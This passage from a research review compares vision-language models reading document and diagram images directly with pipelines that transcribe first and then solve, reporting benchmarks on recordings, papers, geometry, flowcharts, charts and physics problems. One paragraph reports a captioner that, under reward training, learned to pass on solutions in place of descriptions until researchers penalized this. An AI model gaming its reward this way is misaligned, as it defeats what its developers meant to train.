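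Four controls test this explanation against others. If models worked worse from images, converting the source to text would help regardless of the number of calls. To test this, the researchers invented facts, such as the weight of a device that doesn't exist, and put up to 48 of them on a page, as text or as an image of the text. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 found the right number every time in both forms. On blurred images, their accuracy fell to between 15% and 25%. When the models had to add six of the numbers, Gemini scored 100% from text and 99% from images, while Claude scored 82.5% from text and 100% from images.

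These tasks are easy, and when a model scores 100% in both forms, the test cannot show a difference between them. The result is therefore compatible with the gaps of several points that other researchers found on harder mathematics.

In a second control, the researchers varied Gemini's reasoning allowance for the single call from 128 to 32,768 tokens in eight cases. The largest allowance raised average coverage by only 0.005 over the default. On an MIT lecture, it raised coverage from 77% to 81%, compared with 98% for the cascade. The model used the extra tokens to plan its review and never wrote out the source.

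This control also gives a reason to doubt that the cascade helps with papers. The original prompt was worded for audio, so the researchers replaced it with a neutral one for the six papers in this group. With the new prompt and the default allowance, direct inference averaged 73.5% coverage, compared with the cascade's earlier 67.2%, and scored higher on five of the six papers. The comparison is rough because the researchers did not rerun the cascade with the new prompt.

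In the third control, the model had to transcribe and review the document in one call. In three of eight cases, it reached its output limit before writing any review. In four of the other five, its review covered less than the cascade's.

Finally, the researchers gave the second call both the transcript and the original source. Coverage rose in three of the seven cases, fell in three and stayed the same in one. On the six papers, the total number of unsupported claims was 38 with the page images and 37 without. The images therefore did little harm here, whereas on MATH-500 they lowered scores even when the model also had the typed problem.

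Together, the controls are good evidence that the separate second call produces the gains on recordings. They explain less about papers, where there was hardly any average gain. Li and Shi argue that the cascade helps most where the direct review is weakest, and report a correlation of −0.45 between the direct review's coverage and the gain. Some of that correlation is automatic, because the gain is the cascade's score minus the direct score, so a direct score that is low by chance makes the gain larger. Among the ten papers alone, the correlation is only about −0.2.

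### How the cascade breaks

A transcribe-then-solve pipeline can fail because the second call writes too little. A review of about 2,000 words is too short to cover a long paper, whether the model works from images or a transcript. The remedy is to split the transcript into sections, review each one and join the results. On a 104-page NASA report about heat pipes, this raised Gemini's coverage from 78% to 94%, but unsupported claims also rose from 11 to 16.

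Splitting the transcript helps less reliably than that case suggests. Li and Shi repeated it five times on each of the three articles from 2026 and count two successes. For the article on solar cells, they compare an average of 83% with a single cascade run that scored 74%, but the ordinary cascade averaged 84% over five runs, so splitting the transcript gained nothing. On an article about fairness in AI, coverage rose from 36% to 50%, but unsupported claims also rose, from about 16 to 32.

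The cascade can also fail because the solver fills gaps from memory. The report on heat pipes mentions "Reference 2 (Cotter)". Working from the transcript, Claude expanded this to "Cotter's 1965 analysis (LA-3246-MS)". The year and report number may be right, but they are not in the transcript, so Claude must have learned them in training. In the first run, Claude's unsupported claims on this report rose from 4 with direct inference to 20 with the cascade. Five further runs of the cascade averaged 13 unsupported claims. Most of the 20 were expanded references, but in one, Claude misread the transcript and reversed an inequality that was correct there.

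Neither remedy for this failure worked reliably. Removing the citations from the transcript lowered the average from 13.2 to 11.4 claims, a drop that could be due to chance. Requiring a verbatim quotation from the transcript for each claim improved both coverage and faithfulness in one of seven cases. In five of the others, it lowered coverage by 17 to 25 points.

Li and Shi regard their shared reference as the main remaining threat to their results. To check it, they used independent programs to make new references for four cases. Coverage changed in the same direction as before in all four, but only two were papers. In one paper, the gain shrank from 16 to 9 points. In the other, the cascade had already been slightly behind.

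### Questions about real pages

Questions with short answers pose a different problem, because the model has to find one passage but write little. Sun and colleagues tested this on two sets of real pages. QASPER contains questions about scientific papers, and the models received either the text of the whole paper or images of its PDF pages. Sun and colleagues left out questions that depend on tables or figures. For SQuAD, which asks about passages from Wikipedia, they took screenshots of the web pages for 100 questions. GPT-5 judged the answers and could give half marks. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the instruction in the image.

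| Model | QASPER, text | QASPER, page images | QASPER, one-call transcription | SQuAD, text | SQuAD, screenshot | SQuAD, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51.9 | 77.3 | 74.3 | 97.5 | 94.0 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.3 | 70.8 | 56.9 | 95.0 | 84.5 | 85.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.5 | 64.4 | 57.1 | 80.0 | 83.5 | 77.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 49.4 | 61.1 | 55.7 | 98.0 | 84.0 | 86.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 44.0 | 54.4 | 56.2 | 82.5 | 73.5 | 76.5 |

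On QASPER, every model scored 10 to 34 points higher with page images than with text. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because real PDF pages resemble the documents these models are trained on, but that can explain only part of the gain. When they rendered the papers' text as plain images, GPT-5.2 scored 70.9%, 19 points above its score on the same text typed and about 6 below its score on real pages. Qwen2.5-VL-32B showed the same pattern, scoring 37.7% on typed text, 71.4% on rendered text and 76.1% on real pages.

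Most of the advantage therefore comes from using images of any kind, which is odd because the typed text has the same content. Something about the typed condition may have lowered its scores, but the results don't show what. The advantage also depends on the scoring method. When answers were scored by word overlap with the reference answer, GPT-5.2 still did better with page images, but InternVL3-8B did worse.

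QASPER also doesn't test the cascade, which the researchers left out because transcribing such long papers would have cost too much. One-call transcription scored lower than the page images for four of the five models. Its limit of 4,096 tokens is probably too short for a full paper, even without the answer.

Results on SQuAD are also mixed. The cascade scored higher than direct inference on the screenshots with three models and lower with four, counting Pixtral-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which are not in the table. Most models scored lower from the screenshots than from the typed passages, but not necessarily because the screenshots are images. Wikipedia pages change, so a screenshot may not contain the original passage's wording, and a transcript cannot supply an answer that the screenshot lacks. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 95.0% from the typed passage and 84.5% from the screenshot, but 95.5% when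 the researchers rendered the original passage as an image.

Direct comparisons on long documents are rare. According to *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026), most evaluations test only one way of giving the model the pages. In *DISCO* (Benkirane, Goldwater and colleagues, 2026), direct inference gave the right answer 88.0% of the time on single-page forms and letters, compared with 85.1% when a vision-language model transcribed first and 84.1% when an OCR program did.

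On 404 questions about multi-page documents, the order changed, with the OCR pipeline scoring 51.7%, direct inference 49.8% and the cascade with a vision-language model as reader 48.8%. Benkirane and colleagues conclude that OCR pipelines are more reliable for long documents, but the pipeline's lead over direct inference is only about eight questions. The score also counts an answer as right if the correct words appear anywhere in the response. By exact match, direct inference led 21.9% to 18.6% on average.

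*Found but Not Read* gives the model images of 16 pages, with or without the 16 blocks of OCR text from those pages that share the most words with the question. Adding the text may improve results both because text is easier for the model to use and because the selected blocks show it where to look. A full transcript would provide only the first benefit.

### Business documents

Companies have long used OCR followed by a second program to extract data from invoices and delivery notes. *OCR or Not?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models still need the OCR step. It used about 1,000 business documents in many languages from the software company SAP, with half of the test covering supply chains and half finance. The models received the page images, the text from SAP's own OCR program, or both, and had to return fields such as order numbers and quantities in a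 fixed format. The table gives the average F1 over the two halves.

| Model | Image only | OCR text only | Image and OCR text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.8 | 74.1 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 74.3 | 73.6 | 75.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.6 | 72.1 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4o | 72.2 | 72.8 | 73.0 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 71.5 | 66.9 | 72.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.2 | 73.2 | 71.6 |
| Pixtral Large | 63.1 | 73.3 | 70.4 |
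| Claude 3 Opus | 50.1 | 70.1 | 71.5 |

Adding OCR text to the image changed the scores of the top five models by about one point or less, but raised those of the bottom three by 4 to 21 points. This narrowed the differences between models, since even those worst at reading images scored about 70 with the OCR text. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably depend on the extra text even less. The table uses recalculated averages for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the paper's averages don't match the scores for the two halves.

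The two inputs led to different mistakes. A model working from images read the part number KL-840I as KL-8401, while a model working from OCR text took a quantity from the neighbouring row of a table. Shen and colleagues also rewrote the prompt and the field descriptions, which raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's image-only score from 76.8 to 78.9. They present this as better than either input that included OCR text, but they didn't try the improved prompt with OCR text.

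### The cost of the extra calls

A cascade can take far more than two calls on a long document. When Li and Shi had Gemini transcribe the 104-page report in one call, it got stuck repeating the dots in the table of contents and produced only 264 real words. They then transcribed one page per call, so a document of N pages takes N + 1 calls. That is 105 calls for this report, compared with one for direct inference. Recordings need only two or three calls, because the model can transcribe half an hour at a time. For page images, the cascade therefore takes the most calls on the documents where it helped least.

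The cost per question falls when users ask several questions about the same document, because the transcript can be reused. Benkirane and colleagues assume a page of 1,500 image tokens, a transcript of 500 tokens and answers of 100 tokens. Suppose that an output token costs eight times as much as an input token. Measured in input tokens, the costs are:

- direct inference: 1,500 + 8 × 100 = 2,300 per question
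- transcribing the page: 1,500 + 8 × 500 = 5,500, once
- answering from the transcript: 500 + 8 × 100 = 1,300 per question

For a single question, the cascade costs 6,800, about three times as much as direct inference. Each further question saves 1,000, so the cascade is cheaper overall from the sixth question on. This agrees with their estimate that the two methods break even at four to six questions. Using an OCR program as the reader is much cheaper than using a vision-language model. With GPT-5-mini as the solver, the OCR pipeline cost less than direct inference even for one question.

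In the same tests, direct inference took about 4 to 10 seconds on single-page documents, while the cascade with a vision-language model as reader took 17 to 35 seconds. But once the transcript exists, the solver has far less to process. Sun and colleagues estimate that reading a QASPER paper as images takes about 6 to 9 times as much computation as reading it as text for the Qwen and InternVL models, and 29 times as much for Pixtral-12B.

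A system can also choose between text and page images for each question. In *Text, Pixels, or Both?*, a simple program makes this choice based on the words of the question. This method scored 2.0 to 2.7 points higher than using text every time, and its median response time was 30% shorter than with images every time.

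## What is lost when diagrams and layout are turned into text?

A transcript of a printed page can keep nearly everything that matters, because most of the page's meaning lies in the words and their order. In a drawing, much of the meaning lies in shapes, positions and connections, which a transcript can leave out. Suppose a shop's price list shows a picture of a crayon next to "$2", an eraser next to "$1" and a pencil next to "$1.50". An OCR program returns the three prices but not which item each belongs to. From a geometry figure, it returns letters and numbers, but not the lines that meet at each letter or the length each number refers to. From a flowchart, it returns the text in the boxes but not the arrows.

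The model that transcribes an image can record more than its words. It can describe the scene in sentences, fill in a table, list the connections in a diagram or translate the figure into a formal language. Each of these gives it more chances to make mistakes than copying the words does.

### Word problems told in pictures

The price list comes from *GSM8K-V*, which turns 1,319 written word problems into sequences of about four drawings each. In the original wording of this problem, Violetta has 20 dollars and needs crayons in five colours at 2 dollars each, and the question is how much change she gets. In the drawn version, the model has to count the crayons. The OCR text contains the three prices, a bare "20", a few words of speech and the question, but not the number of crayons.

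The designers deliberately made OCR text insufficient. They also tested a richer intermediate, a written description of each scene's objects, their arrangement and any action. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Original text | Images | OCR text | OCR text and images | Scene descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 29.6 | 12.0 | 33.1 | 55.1 |
| GLM-4.5V | 90.6 | 28.3 | 9.3 | 32.2 | 45.0 |
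| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 94.1 | 21.9 | 9.6 | 24.3 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.3 | 15.2 | 3.1 | 16.5 | 31.9 |

Better OCR did not help GPT-4o when it had only the text, and it still scored about 12% with two other OCR programs. When it also had the images, text from those programs raised its score to about 39%.

Scores were 17 to 25 points higher with the descriptions than with the images, but this probably overstates what a real cascade could achieve. An image generator had drawn the images from these same descriptions, so no model had to produce the descriptions by reading the images. Even so, scores with the descriptions were 40 to 47 points lower than with the original wording. If a character eats five apples, one description may list the apples on a table and the next may omit them. Every listed object is correct, but the solver has to infer that someone ate the apples.

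Newer models do better from the images, but the gap remains large. Gemini 3 Pro scored 59.1% from the images and 95.7% from the text, while people given only the images scored 91.2%.

### Receipts, charts and notes

Layout also matters in text-heavy images. The OCR-Reasoning benchmark by Huang and colleagues has 1,069 questions about images such as receipts, financial charts and handwritten notes. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest among the solvers that received only OCR text, with 33.3%. The best model that saw the images, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Vision-Pro, scored 46.8%.

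The fairest comparison is between Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which are the same size and come from the same family. Qwen2.5-32B, working from OCR text, scored almost 10 points lower than Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which was given the images. On questions about spatial relations, the scores were 13.7% and 21.1%. But a strong solver can make up for missing layout. With only OCR text, o3-mini scored 33.3%, while GPT-4o with the image scored 30.7%. On questions about financial and other numerical data, they scored 41.2% and 35.9%.

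Huang and colleagues also sorted Doubao's errors by cause. They attributed 27.2% to misunderstanding the layout and 7.7% to misreading the text, so layout was the larger source of error even when the model worked directly from the image.

### One geometry figure, step by step

Geometry has the most developed formal encodings because theorem-proving programs need exact input. *Verifiable Geometry Problem Solving* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called SD-GPS. A small vision-language model translates a figure and its question into formal statements, and a symbolic solver then works out the answer by applying fixed geometric rules.

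One of their example problems has a circle with centre O and radius 13. The radius OB is perpendicular to the chord CD, which is 24 long, and the task is to find OX. The question never explains where X is. Only the figure shows that X is the point where OB crosses CD. In simplified notation, the problem goes through the system like this:

1. The model reads the labels O, B, C, D and X in the figure and the numbers 13 and 24 in the question.
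2. It writes the relations as symbols: Radius(O) = 13, Perpendicular(OB, CD), Length(CD) = 24, On(X, OB), On(X, CD), Find Length(OX).
3. A parser checks the form of these statements. It rejects undeclared points, for example, and lengths assigned to angles.
4. The solver applies its rules. A radius perpendicular to a chord cuts it in half, so CX is 12. OC is also a radius, so it is 13, and the triangle OXC has a right angle at X. OX is therefore √(13² − 12²) = √25 = 5.

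A transcript of the words alone would lose the information in the two statements that place X on the lines. Without those statements, the solver cannot find the distance from X to O.

Models don't write formal statements for a solver well without training. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model inside SD-GPS answered 36.6% of the problems in Geometry3K, a standard test set, by direct inference. When the researchers prompted it to write the formal statements without training it to do so, accuracy was 0.3%. Kimi-K2.5, a far larger model, fell from 82.9% to 28.5% in the same comparison.

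Training on examples of the formal language raised the small model's result to 74.9%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 79.5%, with rewards for statements that parsed, didn't contradict each other and led the solver to the right answer. Letting the model repair rejected statements, at most twice per problem, raised it to 84.5%. Adding a second model, which suggests intermediate results when the solver gets stuck, raised it to 86.4%. The solver checks each suggestion before using it. According to the paper's appendix, the second model is the larger Qwen3.6-Plus, so the 86.4% doesn't reflect the small model's ability alone.

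### Misread labels that the solver can't repair

Older geometry systems often start with an OCR program that reads the labels. Li and colleagues show such a program reading the length x+1 as x1 and 3x−4 as 3x'−4. It also confused single labels with similar-looking characters, reading b as 6, q as 9 and the point I as a slash. Labels in figures are small and often slanted, and arrows or tick marks run into them.

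A symbolic solver can't repair such errors because it applies its rules to the OCR output as given. Suppose two equal sides are labeled x+1 and 2x−3, so x is 4 and each side is 5. If the first label is misread as x1, the solver parses it as a new unknown, and the equation x1 = 2x − 3 no longer determines x. The solver then stops without an answer, whereas a language model might guess that x1 should be x+1. A misread number is worse because it can lead to a wrong answer with a valid proof, as it can in algebra. If the radius in the circle problem is read as 18 instead of 13, the solver returns √180, about 13.4.

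The table compares systems by the percentage of open-ended problems they solved on Geometry3K and on PGPS9K, a larger set that includes it.

| System | Geometry3K | PGPS9K |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-GPS | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| Auto-GPS with OCR | 65.6 | 62.9 |
| Pi-GPS | 70.6 | 61.4 |
| Pi-GPS with OCR | 66.1 | 56.3 |
| Kimi-K2.5, direct inference | 82.9 | 73.0 |
| SD-GPS | 86.4 | 79.8 |

OCR lowered Auto-GPS's score by 10 to 13 points and Pi-GPS's by about 5. Li and colleagues describe only the OCR versions as fully automatic, which suggests that the other versions start from labels annotated by people. If so, these drops measure the effect of reading the labels by machine.

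SD-GPS is a cascade because its solver sees only the formal statements, although Li and colleagues present it as an end-to-end alternative because one model reads the figure and the question together, with no OCR program first. Its lead over the OCR versions supports using a better reader and a better encoding, not direct inference. Kimi-K2.5's results do support direct inference. It beat both older systems on Geometry3K, even the versions without OCR, but it did not beat Auto-GPS on PGPS9K.

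### Flowcharts and missing arrows

A text version of a flowchart has to record which box leads to which. In *When Can Text Replace Vision?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-122B on 720 questions about 240 flowcharts, such as which boxes directly follow box D. The model answered 27 to 29% correctly from the image (the range allows for 11 missing responses). It answered 22.8% correctly from its own text version of the chart, written without knowing the question, and 87.1% from the chart's source data.

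Part of this gap is artificial. For 124 questions about the relation between two boxes, the expected answer is "connectedTo", a name from the source data that may not appear in the image. The model got 123 of these right from the source data and none from the image or its own text. But the gap is just as wide on questions that don't depend on such names. When asked which boxes follow a given box, the model scored 94.6% from the source data and 23.5% from its own text.

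Malformed output was not the cause either. Retries raised the number of text versions in the required format from 196 to 238 out of 240, but accuracy rose by only 0.7 points. Chart size mattered much more. The model was 39 points less accurate with its own text than with the source data on charts with at most ten boxes, and 85 points less accurate on charts with 21 to 40.

Zhang and colleagues then deliberately corrupted the source data. Changing a single arrow relevant to the question reduced accuracy to almost zero, while the same kind of change elsewhere in the chart did little harm. The share of arrows read correctly is therefore a poor predictor of answer accuracy, as the character error rate is for plain text.

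Other diagrams lost little when converted to text. On computer-generated program flowcharts and logic circuits, the model did about as well from its own text as from the image once retries had fixed any malformed output, and its accuracy was close to perfect either way.

### Seeing and counting in the same drawing

A wrong answer about a diagram can come from a missed line or from a computation that is too hard. *Seeing vs. Counting* (Liu, 2026) separates the two by asking different questions about the same drawing. Many of the drawings are grids of numbered points, with lines between some neighbours. One question asks for the number of spanning trees, which are sets of lines that connect all the points without forming a loop. A standard matrix calculation gives that number quickly. Another asks for the number of routes between two corners that never visit a point twice, and no fast method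 is known for drawings in general. Liu calls such a pair complexity twins. Because the twins share an image, a difference in accuracy between them is unlikely to come from the picture.

One grid of 4 by 5 points has 324,268 spanning trees but only 200 such routes, so the question that is harder in theory has the smaller answer. The size of the answer mattered far more than the theoretical difficulty of the question. When Gemini 3.8 Flash had to reason in words, it gave the exact number in only 2 of 292 attempts where the answer was a million or more. It could usually read these small drawings well enough, and 115 of its 144 wrong answers came with a perfect transcription.

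When the model wrote programs to do the counting on grids from 7 by 7 to 10 by 10 points, reading the grid became the bottleneck. Across 24 of these grids, it missed 38 of 1,384 horizontal lines but only 6 of 1,393 vertical ones. When Liu rotated the image 90 degrees, the misses shifted to the lines that were now horizontal.

That suggested having the model read the grid twice, once upright and once rotated. Wherever the two readings disagree about a line, the model looks at a close-up of the two points concerned. It then writes a program that solves the problem from the combined list of lines. The table shows how many of 60 large problems the model solved when the prompt asked it to name a suitable algorithm before writing the program (middle column) and when the prompt asked only for a program (last column).

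| What the model worked from | Algorithm named first | Program only |
|---|---|---|
| The image, read and solved in one call | 14 | 6 |
| A transcript from two combined readings | 43 | 49 |
| The correct list of lines | 54 | 57 |

The method in the second row adds a second reading and also separates reading from solving, and both changes contribute to the increase from 14 to 43. When asked only to transcribe, the model copied 13 of the 24 grids perfectly in one reading, so a cascade with a single reading would probably have solved about half of the problems. Combining the readings gave perfect copies of 22 grids.

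A second reading of an image helps only if it differs from the first. On 96 new grids, adding a reading of a rotated copy gave 86 perfect transcripts, while repeating the upright reading gave 57. The two upright readings missed 113 of the same lines, but the upright reading and the one rotated by 90 degrees shared only 7 missed lines. Turning the image upside down also gave 86 perfect transcripts. This leaves horizontal lines horizontal, so the gain comes from the different view and not from making the lines vertical. Cutting the image into enlarged pieces made reading worse.

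All of these images are computer-drawn, and photographs may be harder. On 48 large diagrams in more realistic styles, such as transit maps and circuit boards, the method raised the number of perfect transcripts from 13 to 35.

### Charts turned into tables

DePlot (2023) converts a plot into a table, which a language model then uses to answer questions. *Toward a Machine Bertin* (2026) reports that DePlot improved on earlier fine-tuned models by 29.4%, and acknowledges that avoiding machine vision is still the most effective approach in many pipelines. A table drops colours and positions, as *RefChartQA* (2025) points out, so it may not contain the answer to a question about "the red line".

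*InterChart* (Iyengar, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) compared tables with images on questions about one to three charts. The simple charts show one variable each, the synthetic ones come from generated tables, and the real ones are pairs of line charts from Our World in Data. All scores below are percentages from prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Simple, image | Simple, table | Synthetic, image | Synthetic, table | Real, image | Real, table |
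|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.6 | 69.9 | 58.5 | 68.1 | 34.9 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.9 | 50.1 | 37.3 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 18.4 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 52.7 | 33.8 | 31.9 | 22.1 | 21.3 | 12.2 |

Tables improved accuracy in one case out of nine, Gemini on the synthetic charts. Iyengar and colleagues write that tables improve accuracy in many cases, and Gemini's 69.9% with tables on simple charts is higher than the 65.2% it got from images without step-by-step reasoning. But when both used the same kind of prompt, images gave higher accuracy. The synthetic charts favour tables because they were drawn from tables. A real line chart may cover decades and print few of its values, so the reader has to estimate the rest from the axis.

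These models date from 2024, and newer ones probably extract better tables. But *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (2026) still reports weak performance on charts with many data points. To address this, it extracts the table several times and takes the median of each cell.

The transcription format also has to suit the model that answers from it. In *Table Comprehension in Building Codes using Vision Language Models and Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning* (2025), GPT-4.1 converted images of tables into LaTeX, and the smaller models answering from that code struggled with its syntax. *TALENT* (2025) avoids such formats by having a small vision-language model extract the table's text and explain its structure in ordinary sentences. A language model then answers from both.

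### When text can replace the picture

Playing cards are a favourable case for transcribe-then-solve pipelines because a rank and a suit describe a card completely, so nothing is lost in the text. Ontalvilla and colleagues showed models four cards and asked where a fifth belongs in the order, or what the cards add up to under rules about suit and colour. The pipeline scored higher than direct inference in 13 of 14 combinations of model and game. It raised Llama 3.2 11B's score from 11.3% to 44.2% on the sums, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 57.6% to 74.4% on the ordering.

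The cascade did worse than direct inference at counting objects in photographs with both Molmo models, even though a list of objects should be enough to count them. Molmo-7B miscounts most lists, and it found the right objects in only 46.8% of photographs. If the two steps succeed independently, its cascade should get about 18% right, and it got 16.1%. By the same calculation, Molmo-72B's cascade should get 52.5% right. It got 53.3%, compared with 57.5% for direct inference.

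Text can therefore replace an image when the answer depends on a limited number of separate facts that a person could write down and check, such as the suits of cards or the lines in a grid. Even then, the reader has to transcribe the relevant facts correctly, which current models often fail to do on large diagrams, and the solver has to use them well. Text is a poor substitute when the content varies continuously, like the height of a curve between two gridlines, or when the picture implies something a description would not list, like the eaten apples.

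How much is lost when a scientific diagram is turned into text probably depends on the subject. *DISSECT* (2026) tested 18 models on 12,000 chemistry and biology questions. The open models could describe the diagrams but failed to reason over them, so a separate call that works from the description might help them. The closed models had largely overcome this problem. Chemistry questions depended more on the image itself than biology questions did, and the models' perception also fell further short on them.

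## What keeps reading errors out of the final answer?

If the reader in the homework app drops the exponent from "2x² + 3 = 53", the app can still avoid the wrong answer 25. A solver that also has the photograph can check the transcript against it. A program or a person can also correct the transcript before it reaches the solver. Developers can also train the model to make fewer reading errors.

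### Keeping the image next to the transcript

Khaki and colleagues gave models 5,000 rendered mathematics problems in four forms. DeepSeek-OCR, an external model, produced the transcripts. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Input | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 64.19 | 79.94 |
| Image | 58.77 | 73.94 |
| Image and transcript | 63.89 | 76.37 |
| Transcript | 58.80 | 77.49 |

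Qwen2.5-VL-7B did no better with the transcript alone than with the image alone, but giving it both recovered 5.1 of the 5.4 points it lost when it got images instead of text. The transcripts evidently had flaws that hurt this solver, and the image seems to have made up for them.

GPT-5 scored only 2.5 points lower with the transcript than with the original text, perhaps because a stronger solver can repair more errors from context. Adding the image to the transcript lowered its score by 1.1 points, or 56 problems. Khaki and colleagues write that the combination made GPT-5 worse, but that is true only relative to the transcript alone, since the combination still beat the image alone by 2.4 points.

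In the tests by Lau and colleagues, adding the image to a correct typed problem lowered scores by 2 to 8 points. Keeping the image helps when the transcript is faulty and the solver can't repair it, but it lowers accuracy somewhat when the transcript is good. The image tokens also make the solver's call more expensive.

Using a sample of 300, Khaki and colleagues also found that the problems Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved only with the transcript averaged 87 tokens, compared with 61 for those it solved with or without it. The researchers infer that small models struggle with dense images. But longer problems are probably harder in general, and the comparison leaves out any problems the model solved only without the transcript.

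All of these images were clean. The researchers also degraded them with blur, noise, tinted paper and slight rotation. When the models answered from the degraded images, GPT-5's accuracy fell by 1.3 points and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's barely changed. The researchers did not repeat the transcript conditions on these images, where protection against reading errors would probably matter more.

Their appendix also covers Qwen3-VL models with 2 and 4 billion parameters, whose modality gaps were only 2.2 and 1.1 points. These scores come from a subset of 814 problems and aren't comparable with the others. The 2-billion model solved 86.5% of the subset from text, a higher share than GPT-5 solved of the full set, so the subset must have been easier or the marking more lenient.

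The main proposal is to train a model to write and run Python code while it solves a problem. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 58.8% to 61.0% on the rendered problems and from 32.5% to 38.0% on real homework photographs. Training on the same problems with ordinary written solutions gave 58.1% and 34.2%. Code prevents algebra and arithmetic mistakes, but it can't correct a misread problem.

### A winning pipeline for physics problems

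A more elaborate pipeline can repair the transcript before the solver starts. SeePhys Pro is a benchmark that presents the same physics problems at four levels, from typed text at Level 1 to a single image containing the whole problem at Level 4. Level 5 consists of photographs. Kwak, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate and Visual Information Extraction for SeePhys Pro*, describe the system that won a contest on this benchmark at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. At Level 4 it works as follows:

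1. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a fast model from Google, estimates three times where the boundary between text and figure lies. The program combines the estimates, draws the line on the image and asks the model whether the split is clean. It can move the line up to five times.
2. Ordinary image processing sharpens the figure. The researchers avoided a generative model here because it might alter the content.
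3. Gemini transcribes the text region and tries again if the output contains commentary instead of the problem.
4. Gemini redraws the figure as SVG, a text format that describes a drawing by its lines, labels and coordinates.
5. Gemini combines the text and the figure into one complete problem statement. The prompt tells it to copy every value exactly and to flag anything illegible instead of guessing.
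6. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve the problem, and a further step picks the majority answer. If all three disagree, Gemini checks their solutions against the figure, discards the doubtful ones, and the models try again, at most twice.

The table shows how accuracy on the 200 public Level 4 questions changed with the form of the input.

| What the solvers received | Accuracy (%) |
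|---|---|
| Original image | 54.0 |
| Figure turned into text, no image | 71.0 |
| Figure turned into text, and image | 73.5 |
| Description, SVG and image | 76.5 |
| Separate OCR text, SVG and description | 77.5 |

The first step accounts for most of the gain, but better reading may not explain all of that step. Kwak and colleagues state that the solving stage was the same in every row, yet 54.0% is also their score for GPT-5.5 answering alone. If that row used a single solver, some of the 17-point jump comes from having three. On the typed problems of Level 1, which require no image reading, the three solvers and the selection step raised accuracy from 72.0% to 80.5%. The last two steps in the table added six and two correct answers, while near-identical submissions to the contest's automatic grader differed by one to three questions. The researchers report the best score when repeated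 runs varied.

In one of their examples, a coil turns in a magnetic field that covers only half of it, which only the figure shows. Solving from the image, Claude overlooked this, treated the field as covering the whole coil, and got a peak voltage of 40 V, twice the correct value. The written description included the detail, and with it all three solvers noted the half field and agreed on the right option.

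The pipeline helped much less where the image held less of the problem. At Level 2, where the figure contains only part of the information, adding a description raised accuracy from 79.0% to 83.0%. At Level 3, the gain was 2.5 points, or five questions. On the 30 photographs of Level 5, the extraction steps brought no measurable gain, and the three solvers together scored about 50%, compared with 93.3% for Gemini alone. On some of these questions, which have answer options drawn in the picture, GPT-5.5 and Claude gave the computed value instead of the option's letter and outvoted Gemini's correct letters.

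On the contest's private questions, the system scored 74.5% at Level 1 and 71.3% at Level 4, so it nearly closed the modality gap. It makes at least ten model calls for each Level 4 question before comparing the answers.

### Corrections by people

People can also correct the transcript by hand. Dang, Vo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ViExam* on 210 Vietnamese exam questions with charts, diagrams or other figures. OpenAI's o3 answered 77.62% correctly by direct inference. When people cropped out the figures and corrected o3's transcript of the text, it answered 78.10% correctly, one more question than by direct inference. When they also corrected its descriptions of the figures, it reached 83.33%, twelve more questions than by direct inference.

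Correcting the text could help only a little because o3 already read it well, with a character error rate of 3.9%. o3 had more trouble with the figures. It scored 87.62% on 210 text-only questions of similar difficulty, so the corrected figure descriptions closed a little over half of the gap between questions with and without figures.

The result probably overstates the value of the description step somewhat, because a person who edits a description knows what the question asks and may add an inference along with the visual facts. The method also needs someone to work through every question, which is practical for a few important documents but not for a homework app.

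### A trained captioner and a stronger solver

Some systems use a small vision-language model to describe the image and a stronger language model, which can't see the image, to solve the problem. The description can be wrong or leave out what the solver needs. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning*, train the small model, or captioner, to avoid both errors. For each training question, the captioner writes several descriptions and a text-only solver answers from each. A description earns a reward if the solver's answer is correct, so the captioner becomes more likely to include the details that the answer depends on.

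At first the captioner learned to solve the problem itself and pass on the solution, which also earned the reward. So the researchers penalized outputs that led to a correct answer but contained no description. When the system is in use, the solver receives the captioner's description and its tentative solution.

With Qwen3-8B as the solver, the method raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 42.0% to 53.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but it added only 3.7 points for the 32-billion-parameter version. Much of the gain comes from the solver. Before any training, Qwen3-8B working from an ordinary caption and the tentative solution scored about 7 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone. Developers can also switch to a better solver later without retraining the captioner. Replacing Qwen3-8B with a larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, raised the 32-billion-parameter version's average from 55.9% to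 57.4%.

A fixed description can still omit something that the solver finds it needs partway through the problem. In *Be My Eyes*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let the solver ask for it. The two models exchange messages for up to five turns, and then the vision-language model gives the final answer. The researchers trained it on 12,145 conversations in which GPT-4o played both parts. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two benchmarks of university-level questions and two of visual mathematics.

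| System | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | MathVista | MathVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, question text only | 54.8 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
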